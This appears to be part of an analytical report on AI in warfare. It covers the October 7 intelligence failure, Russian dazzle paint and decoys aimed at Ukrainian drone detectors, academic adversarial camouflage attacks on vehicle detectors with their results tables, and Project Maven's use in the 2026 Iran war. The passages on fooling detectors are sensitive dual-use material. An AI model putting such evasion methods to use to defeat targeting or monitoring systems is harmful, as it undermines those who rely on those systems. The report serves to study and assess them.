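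AI has no identifiable role in the official findings on the failure. The Turgeman committee listed six main causes, none of them a technical fault: a mistaken concept of the threat, poor intelligence, neglect of "Jericho Wall", a flawed organisational culture, a persistent gap between the defined threats and the army's response to them, and bad decisions and deployment that night. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the February 2025 findings, but such surveillance includes ordinary cameras and fence sensors. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others, DW reports.

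Human lookouts reported the attackers at 6:31, so the performance of any learned detector watching the fence at Nahal Oz made little difference to the outcome. Software could have done more harm earlier, by sorting intelligence in a way that hid unusual items from analysts. New Lines Magazine argues that human biases entered the algorithms that sorted surveillance data from Gaza and made atypical information easier to miss. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a warning that an algorithm suppressed. The best-known warnings did reach people, since officers had read "Jericho Wall" and commanders discussed a possible raid three hours before it happened.

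AI may have played a larger role than the available evidence shows. The army investigated itself, without the cooperation of the Shin Bet security service, and much of the intelligence remains secret. According to Ynet, the Turgeman committee judged only nine of the 25 inquiries it reviewed to be thorough and reliable. Those nine included two of the most relevant here, on the defensive concept for the Gaza border and on Southern Command's intelligence. The committee considered five others too poor to learn from.

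A warning model might have connected the drone activity, the movements into tunnels and the captured plan, "Jericho Wall". But if it had been trained on Gaza's recent past, its data would have covered mainly rockets, riots, tunnels and small raids, with no assault of this size. Anyone adding such an assault to the training data would first have had to treat the plan as a credible threat.

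## Painted vehicles and decoys against drone vision in Ukraine

In late May 2026, Russian truck crews in occupied Ukraine painted their trucks with black and white stripes, apparently so that the software on Ukrainian drones would no longer recognise them. This required only a few tins of paint, but no public measurement shows how well it works.

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KamAZ trucks in the first photographs and distinguished two patterns, one with fairly straight, zebra-like stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover nearly the whole truck, including the wheels. They resemble the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917, which left a ship visible but made it harder for an officer at a submarine's periscope to judge its course and speed. Recognition software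 does not use the same visual cues as a human observer, as the Ukrainian publication Defense Express points out in SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*, so the naval precedent does little to predict whether the paint will work against drones.

### What the drone does and what its operator does

The stripes are probably a response to the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that flies into its target and explodes. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that it costs $6,000. The basic Hornet has a range of about 50 kilometres, but an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*) that units modify the engine and add satellite communications to reach up to 250 kilometres. At that distance from the front, trucks carry more cargo and Russia has too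 much road to guard. Citing one defence source, Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

Software does a different job at each stage of such a flight. On the way to the target area, it can replace satellite navigation by comparing roads and rivers in the camera's view with stored satellite images, according to an official account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). During the search, an object detector flags possible targets in the video. The operator picks one, and a tracking program steers the drone into it, even if Russian jamming cuts the link.

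In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify a target and to retrain the model for new surroundings. A year later the Azov officer said that the software could recognise and attack a target without the operator, but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to a person. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Outsiders cannot easily check this. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, says it is very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike. The Hornet's maker declined to comment on how the drone is piloted. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that it does not support fully autonomous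 target selection, but was speaking about the Bumblebee, a smaller drone.

Paint mainly threatens the search. Once an operator has selected a truck, the tracker may only need to follow that part of the picture, and bold stripes could even make this easier. How much the paint matters therefore depends on how closely someone watches the video. If the detector finds a truck with probability d, and the operator independently notices it with probability h, then

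P(found) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

Suppose the paint reduces d from 0.8 to 0.3, both invented values. For an operator who watches one drone's video throughout, with h at 0.9, the chance of finding the truck falls only from 98% to 93%. But if the same person supervises a dozen drones and mostly waits for alerts, h may be 0.1, and the chance falls from 82% to 37%. The Azov officer says that AI lets his unit launch several drones at once, so the campaign could realistically move toward the second case. People still fly the drones remotely, but Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects such disguises to become common as AI takes over more of the work, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

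### Why stripes might confuse a detector

A detector trained on Russian trucks may have learned to rely on forest green paint and the letter Z, which many vehicles in the invasion carry. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that he expects such a detector to do worse on striped trucks if its training images contain none. Humphreys describes the striped trucks as out of distribution. The detector might still respond to the wheels and outline, but with too little confidence to trigger an alert.

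Developers could train a detector to accept a much wider variety of trucks, but De Cubber warns against this. A detector trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military. Russian military trucks share roads with civilian traffic, so Ukraine has good reason to keep the categories narrow, but narrow categories are more likely to exclude an unfamiliar vehicle.

Stripes may also have little effect. The Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. Russian crews have been adding logs, nets and metal cages to their vehicles for years, so the video probably includes many vehicles modified this way. A model trained on it may have learned to rely less on a vehicle's surface appearance than De Cubber assumes.

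A thermal camera may not register the stripes, because it records heat from the truck's engine and body. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), expects the paint to offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, adds that the outcome depends on how the software combines the two cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

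People on both sides expect the paint to fail. A Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk told UNITED24 Media, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." The Azov officer said in early June that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but the stripes had then been in use for only about two weeks. Both men have an obvious interest in discouraging the enemy. A pro-Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana also thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. He had less reason to dismiss it, but he offered no data either.

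Measuring the paint's effect would be hard even for the two armies. Vesti.bg reports that a monitoring group called Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but nobody can calculate a strike rate from that count without knowing how many painted and unpainted trucks were on the road. Photographs of burnt striped trucks would show only that the paint does not always work. If an unpainted truck had a 2% chance of being hit on each trip and paint halved that chance, someone would need to record about 2,300 trips by each kind of truck to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups would also have to use similar roads at similar times, which is unlikely if commanders paint the trucks on the most dangerous routes first.

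### Retraining against repainting

Most experts expect any one pattern to have a short life. Humphreys told RFE/RL that Ukraine would need to retrain its software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and start the cycle again. If Russia introduces a new pattern every P days, and Ukraine needs R days from its first appearance to field a retrained model, the paint works for at most

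R / P

of the time, provided that R is shorter than P. With R at 10 days and P at 40, again invented, that is a quarter of the time. The swirling pattern may already be a second round, although it could also just be another crew's idea of the same thing.

Ukraine has some advantages in this contest. Its drones record video of the vehicles they approach, which gives developers many of the images they need. Developers can also generate artificial images of painted trucks, a method The War Zone describes as fast. Russia must repaint trucks across the occupied territory, and it has trouble finding out when a pattern has stopped working, because a driver who reaches his destination does not know whether a drone overlooked him or never flew over his road. The Azov officer says that equipment normally becomes obsolete within about three months and that every unit therefore needs its own laboratory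 to modify its drones.

The cycle could end if a model retrained on ten patterns learns to ignore a vehicle's surface and use its outline, because it would then recognise the vehicle under an eleventh without more training. Organised red-teaming could help by producing some of those patterns before the enemy does. But The War Zone says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and reports a concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on each one for little gain.

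Retraining can also make the paint a liability. The War Zone suggests that drones could search specifically for stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that an overtrained detector might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Both points can be right, because a striped truck on a military track near the front is almost certainly Russian army property, while a highway has enough advertising to cause false alarms.

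### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried to change the appearance of valuable equipment before. A satellite photograph of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres covering its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. Russia also added dark shading to warships in Crimea, which broke up their outlines. According to The War Zone, this had the same purpose.

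Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, appears to be the only American official on record about the tyres. In September 2024, while discussing AI models and their data, she called them a "classic unclassified example" and said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats her remark as confirmation of its theory, but it falls short of that because she was illustrating a general weakness of computer vision. In the published quotation she names no model, gives no detection rate and does not claim that a Ukrainian weapon missed a bomber because of tyres. No public measurements supply these details.

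It's also unclear whether a seeker fooled by tyres would be using machine learning. A seeker can match images without it, by sliding a stored picture across the camera image to find the best fit. Tyres could spoil the fit by covering the straight edges of the wing, and the remedy would then be a new stored picture instead of new training. Tyres have one advantage over paint, because crews can remove them before a flight and put them back in a different arrangement.

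### Patterns computed in the laboratory

In a more sophisticated version of the trick, a computer designs a vehicle's surface to defeat a particular detector. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They edited photographs so that cars and other vehicles blended with their surroundings, or with something typical of the scene such as grass, while also reducing a detector's confidence. The tests used 728 aerial images of cars in New Zealand and 400 ordinary photographs. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work.

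The table gives average precision, the 0-to-100 measure also used in the studies of camouflaged objects described earlier. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the vehicle enough. Where two numbers appear, the pattern came from two different detectors.

| Images | Detector tested | Original vehicles | Pattern computed against this detector | Pattern computed against another detector |
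|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 97.8 | 12.4 | 33.7 |
| Aerial | YOLOv5 | 97.4 | not tested | 32.3 and 38.6 |
| Aerial | YOLOv8 | 95.4 | not tested | 19.3 and 25.2 |
| Ordinary | Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary | ViTDet | 91.4 | 15.9 | 40.0 |
| Ordinary | YOLOv5 | 88.3 | not tested | 30.2 and 34.4 |
| Ordinary | YOLOv8 | 90.7 | not tested | 39.0 and 39.6 |

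These drops are large, and the last column is the most worrying for an army because an enemy would rarely have a copy of its detector. The patterns also fooled language models that can examine images, whose accuracy in telling whether a vehicle was present in the aerial photographs fell from 96.3% to about 11%. Older methods that add faint noise or a small patch did much less damage, and one of them reduced Faster R-CNN's score on aerial images only from 98.3 to 98.0.

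However, the software computed each pattern for one photograph and one view, but a real truck's paint has to work from every angle and in every kind of light. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. Each aerial image was also a small crop, about 14 metres across at the stated resolution, whereas a drone has to search a whole road. In a physical test, the team projected patterns onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. This shows that the effect can persist in photographs of physical objects, but projecting patterns indoors is very different from painting a truck that will be seen in mud and sunlight.

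*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* also included a study in which people chose which of several methods produced the camouflage that best matched the surroundings. They chose the paper's patterns in 53% of cases for the version that copies a vehicle's immediate surroundings and in 85% for the other version. The participants did not have to find the vehicles, so the study does not show that a drone operator would overlook one.

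Printed patterns have done much worse in a test with real decals. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for the flat top of a vehicle, seen from almost directly above. They used only colours that one particular printer could reproduce and removed detail too fine for the camera to record. They then compared each design with a control patch of the same size, which most studies fail to do. In simulation, the design added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate on any of the four detectors. Much of the raw effect came from simply having an object on the vehicle.

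That result lends some support to the use of tyres, since it suggests that a fairly arbitrary object on a roof or wing can lower detection without a computed design. But it comes from simulated vehicles and flat decals, so it cannot show how much a layer of tyres would lower detection of a bomber.

Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they tested printed decals physically, but the test was too small to rule one out. It put an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which is above the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. A test of only 21 trials, all of them failures, would give the same limit at 95% confidence.

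Distance explains part of the difficulty. In one setting that Shrestha and colleagues use, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres on the ground, so a panel two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. From twice the height with the same camera, it would span 18. Earlier experiments they review are consistent with this. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective as the camera moved away. Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested. Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. However, Du and colleagues installed patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack still worked, which suggests that computed patterns can be effective outside the laboratory.

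A computed pattern can be inconspicuous, but it may depend on precise colours and details that distance, dirt and printing can ruin. Russia's half-metre-wide stripes are conspicuous but survive all three. However, they rely on the detector not having been trained on them, and no one has published a test of broad hand-painted stripes on military vehicles against a modern detector. The large drops in the table are therefore poor evidence that Russia's paint works, though they are good evidence that a detector's score on ordinary vehicles is a weak guide to its performance on altered ones.

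### Decoys and wasted munitions

Paint produces misses, while decoys produce false alarms. Let N be the number of real targets and D the number of decoys, s the detection rate for real targets, and f the share of decoys that the system accepts as real. If the attacker engages everything the system accepts, the share of engaged objects that are real is

Ns / (Ns + Df)

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker faces 20 real trucks and 60 decoys. He detects 80% of the trucks and mistakes half the decoys for trucks, so he engages 16 trucks and 30 decoys. About 35% of these targets are real. If he has ten drones and chooses among the 46 targets at random, he will attack three or four trucks on average.

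Dividing the top and bottom by Ns gives

1 / (1 + (D/N) · (f/s))

so the share depends only on the number of decoys per target and on how well the system separates the two. It also shows how paint and decoys can reinforce each other. Halving s to 0.4 with paint lowers the share to 21%, as does doubling the decoys to 120. The owner of the trucks should prefer the paint if it really has that effect, because it hides eight more trucks from the drones, while the extra decoys only use up the attacker's munitions.

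The attacker can raise the detector's threshold. If that reduced f from 0.5 to 0.1 and s from 0.8 to 0.6, two-thirds of the engaged objects would be real, but the detector would miss eight trucks instead of four. The higher threshold makes more sense when drones are scarcer than opportunities to strike. A unit with thousands of cheap drones may prefer wasting some to missing more trucks.

Cost can be treated in a similar way. A decoy uses up f munitions on average, so if a munition costs w, the decoy is worth its price on this narrow measure when the price is below

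f · w

If f is 0.5, a decoy used against a $6,000 Hornet is worth $3,000. A full-sized imitation truck with a heat source could easily cost more than that. An outline painted on concrete costs almost nothing, which may be why Russia has, according to RFE/RL, painted the shapes of aircraft and submarines at its bases. An outline that attracted only one in a hundred $1 million missiles would still be worth $10,000.

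The clearest real example of this exchange is Russia's use of unarmed foam and wooden drones alongside its armed Shaheds, which Maurin (2026) describes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. He cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western air-defence missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so a defender who fires one at a decoy spends far more than the attacker did. But Ukraine also has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. A decoy priced near $10,000 costs more than shooting it down this way, unless several Stings miss it.

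A defender may be right to fire an expensive missile even when half of the approaching drones are fake. If an armed drone would do $2 million of damage, the expected damage from an unidentified one is $1 million, which justifies firing a $500,000 missile. Following this rule still depletes the defender's missiles. These decoys also provide little evidence about machine vision, because they carry a Luneburg lens, a device that returns a strong radar echo. Radar could mistake them for armed drones whether or not a learned model interpreted the echo.

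### Does automation favour the deceiver?

Maurin thinks deception becomes more valuable as armies automate their sensing. Drones now make it very hard to hide movement on open ground, so he recommends that commanders give the enemy false things to find. He argues that deception now targets the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including its speed, as well as the opposing commander. The idea is plausible because copies of one classifier share the same blind spots, while those of human observers vary.

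Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a related argument in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He doubted that AI would let a nuclear power reliably find all of an enemy's hidden weapons, partly because the enemy can also use AI, to deceive.

Maurin's best example involves deceiving people. In January 2025 he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, where nobody knew who held a certain trench. He made a false radio call, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position. No classifier was involved, and Maurin states that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed. He also founded Fog Defence,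 a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Sensor fusion is one way to counter decoys. Suppose a thermal camera checks everything the first detector accepts, and passes 90% of the real trucks but only 20% of the decoys. In the earlier example, s falls to 0.72 and f to 0.1. The share of engaged objects that are real trucks rises from 35% to 71%, but the drones find about 14 trucks instead of 16. If the decoys contain heaters and the camera passes 90% of them too, the share stays at 35%, and adding the camera makes the result slightly worse because the drones still find fewer real trucks.

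Maurin accepts much of the argument about fast retraining. A decoy may work when the enemy first meets it, but a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as a fake. He adds that even a rejected decoy can take up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity, though he calls this a hypothesis too. The extra load on a classifier is probably slight, since a detector processes a video frame in a fraction of a second whatever the frame contains, but the burden on an analyst could be serious if decoys triple the number of objects to check.

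Human confirmation should work well against zebra stripes, which a person can easily see through, but it is less reliable against a disguise meant to fool people. UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает*, which relays a report by Defense Express, describes a military Ural truck in northern Crimea with a blue cab, an orange body and welded parts that made it resemble a civilian dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes, and only the black number plate gave the truck away. A detector might well classify such a truck as civilian with high confidence, because it has learned to associate that appearance with civilian trucks, and a thermal camera would show an ordinary warm engine. Defense Express says the disguise violates international humanitarian law and endangers civilians, since a drone operator would struggle to see the colour of a number plate from the air. If Ukraine responds by attacking trucks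 that look civilian, it will hit some civilian trucks.

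## Project Maven from exercises to the Iran war of 2026

Project Maven, the American military's best-known AI programme, had trouble with Russian vehicles in Ukraine in early 2022, four years before any were painted in stripes. Its software could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. The Pentagon has since used Maven in a far larger campaign, the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Commanders have praised the speed of that campaign, but Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven's main software, declined to comment on how well Maven performed in it.

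### From a yellow box to a strike

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The name now covers both the machine-learning models that recognise objects and Maven Smart System, the platform that receives their results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from image to attack.

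The platform gathers satellite and drone images, radar data, intercepted signals and much else. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. When an operator selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons to strike it. The operator can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike from the same screen, and watch the result. The platform's map also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

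Some of the gain in speed comes from gathering data automatically rather than from recognising objects. Officers used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its first years, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, his estimate implies that automating collection alone would let them do about 33 times as much analysis in the same hours.

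Since late 2024 the platform has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of one kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Pentagon has moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

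Accounts differ on whether Claude finds targets. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press investigations, reports that Claude recommended targets and supplied their coordinates. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the language models do not find targets in images but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Both accounts can be right if Claude ranks detections made by other models. In that case, an analyst who rechecked an image could confirm that it showed a missile battery, but could not tell whether the battery deserved its rank.

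### Exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which sends troops to crises at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco interviewed participants and attended one of the preparatory exercises.

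Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This is the system's most impressive published result, but it measures staff efficiency, and an efficient staff can process wrong targets as quickly as right ones. Practice targets also have no crews trying to survive, so the result doesn't show how well Maven handles evasion.

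Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Divided among 20 people, that would be 50 each, or one every 72 seconds. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst may need only a few seconds to confirm an obvious tank in a desert, but would need longer to decide whether a covered truck is carrying a missile.

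During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. The project worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, which suits software that has to keep up with new conditions. But soldiers can see the weather change. If an enemy began to hide his vehicles in a new way, the staff might see only fewer yellow boxes on the screen and conclude that he had fewer vehicles.

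### Accuracy in the desert, the forest and the snow

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the best-known accuracy figures, which come from Manson's February 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. In tests, the corps's human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. These results are old, and developers have presumably retrained the models several times since.

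They also say less about a human and a machine working together than one might think. Suppose that both figures are detection rates and that the two make their mistakes independently. If an analyst and Maven both search every image, together they find

1 − (1 − 0.60)(1 − 0.84) = 93.6%

of the objects. If the analyst looks only at what Maven has marked, the result is

0.60 × 0.84 = 50.4%

which is worse than either alone. A hurried staff is likely to work in the second way.

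Even so, having analysts check Maven's marks can be better than having them search on their own. If 1,000 vehicles were spread evenly over an area and analysts had time to search only a tenth of it, they would find 84 on their own. If Maven searched the whole area and the analysts checked its marks, they would find 504, provided that false alarms did not use up their time. Maven's developers similarly told Manson that the algorithms were meant to search far more ground than people could and to show them what to verify.

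Other published figures vary widely. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson described what happened when the military moved the models to new places. Kraus covers the models' first deployment, in Somalia.

| Setting | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| 18th Airborne Corps tests, published in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified, against 84% for analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
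| Philippines | Accuracy of 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |

The rows do not form a trend. The Somalia figure is the share of Maven's marks that were wrong, while the figure from the corps's tests seems to be the share of objects that Maven got right. The other two figures are not defined. Maven's team told Manson that it had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Judging by the 84% figure, the corps seems to have established one later, at least for its own analysts and its own test.

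Maven's worst early reviews came from Somalia, as did one of its first successes. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked too many things. Operators soon stopped using it. After a specialist had spent time there helping them adjust it, during a live operation an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is evidence that a detector can beat people at finding someone who is trying to hide, but it is a single case, and nobody has published how many hidden people the same software missed.

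A correct detection can also contribute to a disaster. In October 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home, two of whom died. The American military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly found a vehicle but people wrongly decided that it was hostile, an error that a higher detection rate would not have prevented.

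In Ukraine, the models failed at first because they had been trained on other landscapes and equipment. They could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and companies retrained the algorithms, in some cases overnight, after which scores recovered. By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, with 70 on some days and a record of 267, according to Kraus.

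This repair was quick and useful, but a column of tanks on an open road is an unusually easy source of training images and provides few examples of tanks under trees or inside barns. Manson's account of the recovery does not give the new scores, so nobody outside the programme can compare them with the 60% from the exercises.

More data has not always solved the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it. A drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. In Bateman and Manson, she adds that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones she investigated, partly because engineers struggled to fit the algorithms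 to different models.

### Thirteen thousand targets

In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson (2026) quotes figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models. The official told her that these models had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it again to 5,000.

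On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. CSIS put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day, according to Newsmax. If the software could prepare 5,000 targets a day, something else must have limited the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or the number of places worth hitting.

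*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the total of 13,000 to the end of the first month. The White House's figure of 38 days is more likely to be right, because Manson quoted a Central Command figure of 7,800 in a podcast published on 27 March.

Nobody knows how much AI contributed to this pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Manson warned Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets, which are fixed sites. Planners could have known the coordinates of many of them for years and approved the strikes before the war. The learned models probably contributed more to finding targets that moved or appeared during the fighting, but the White House total, as Klare reports it, does not separate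 the two kinds.

The total also contains no information about correct identification. If American forces struck N targets and a share c of them were what the staff believed them to be, the number of mistakes is

N · (1 − c)

If 99% of the 13,000 targets were correct, there would be 130 mistakes, and if 90% were correct, there would be 1,300. The published total would be the same in both cases. According to Klare, the White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, while The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

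Critics of the campaign therefore look at what happens between detection and strike. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists military uses of AI, including estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of a strike, but finds the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people work in parallel and may have reviewed fixed sites long before. For targets that appeared that day, they presumably had much less time than in earlier wars, since the software would otherwise have been of little use.

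Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, was more concerned that nobody might check the results afterwards. He argued that without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Estimating c also requires someone to examine, after the strike, what had been at the coordinates.

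### Launchers that stay hidden

By July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited in O'Connor's article. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Both can be true because a target list contains only what the attacker has found. If Iran had 400 missile launchers and the Americans found and struck 250, the list would be empty but 150 launchers would remain. Iran could also have built or repaired weapons after the strikes, so its continued attacks do not show how well it had hidden the original ones.

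If a launcher is buried where no camera or radar can detect it, Maven has nothing to classify, and a human analyst would do no better with the same data. Other information may still reveal the site, such as intercepted messages or images taken during its construction. Controllers in the Unified Vision wargame assumed this problem away.

Mobile launchers are the kind of target for which Maven's speed should help most. Let T be the time a launcher stays in the open. To hit it, the attacker needs

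t(find) + t(decide) + t(weapon) < T

where the last term is the time the weapon takes to arrive. With invented numbers, assume that the launcher is in the open for 30 minutes, the software finds it after 5, and a missile needs 15 to reach it. A staff that takes an hour to decide will always be too late, while one that takes a minute has time to spare. But even an instant decision leaves a total of 20 minutes. A crew that learns to fire and leave in 18 will escape, without disguising anything or knowing how the software works.

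Decoys would test the learned component more directly. As with trucks in Ukraine, how much the attacker wastes on decoys depends on how many there are for each real target and how often the software mistakes them for real targets. The accounts of the campaign by Klare, CSIS and RUSI do not mention decoys, so they give neither number. This does not show that Iran used none or that Maven identified them. A successful decoy looks like a real target on the operator's screen, so a strike on one may well be counted among the 13,000.

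Pictures of decoy aircraft painted on the ground spread widely online during the war, but they are very weak evidence that the decoys fooled anyone. Image generators can produce such a picture in seconds, so to be credible it needs at least a known photographer, date and place, or a matching satellite image. Even a genuine photograph would show only that someone had painted a decoy. Showing that it fooled anyone would also require a record that a weapon had been aimed at it, and blaming Maven would require a record that Maven had marked it as a target.

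An attacker can also waste munitions on wreckage, even if no one intended it as a decoy. If a model cannot recognise that a vehicle has been destroyed, as happened with the tanks in Ukraine, it may list that vehicle as a target again. According to Klare, Maven can now review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. This saves time when the reports are accurate, but a mistake in one can carry straight into the next list. An army could exploit this by leaving its wrecks in place and parking working launchers among them, though it is not known whether Iran did so.

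### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Klare puts the total at more than 170. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

The school had once been part of a military base. Money.bg reports that it became separate from the base around 2017 and that, according to people familiar with the preliminary investigation, the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and that the building had entered an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision.

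Officials quoted by The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and RUSI also attributes it to people who had not kept the data up to date. This account fits the map, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation if the second fault is confirmed. An AI-generated list can turn an old database mistake into a recommendation, and staff then have less reason to ask where the recommendation came from.

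A person working only from the old record would have made the same mistake, but someone looking at a recent image might have avoided it, because bright murals on the school's walls were visible even from satellites, according to Money.bg. Maven's blue outlines for schools are probably only as accurate as the records behind them. If a database still lists a school as part of a base, the map may not outline it.

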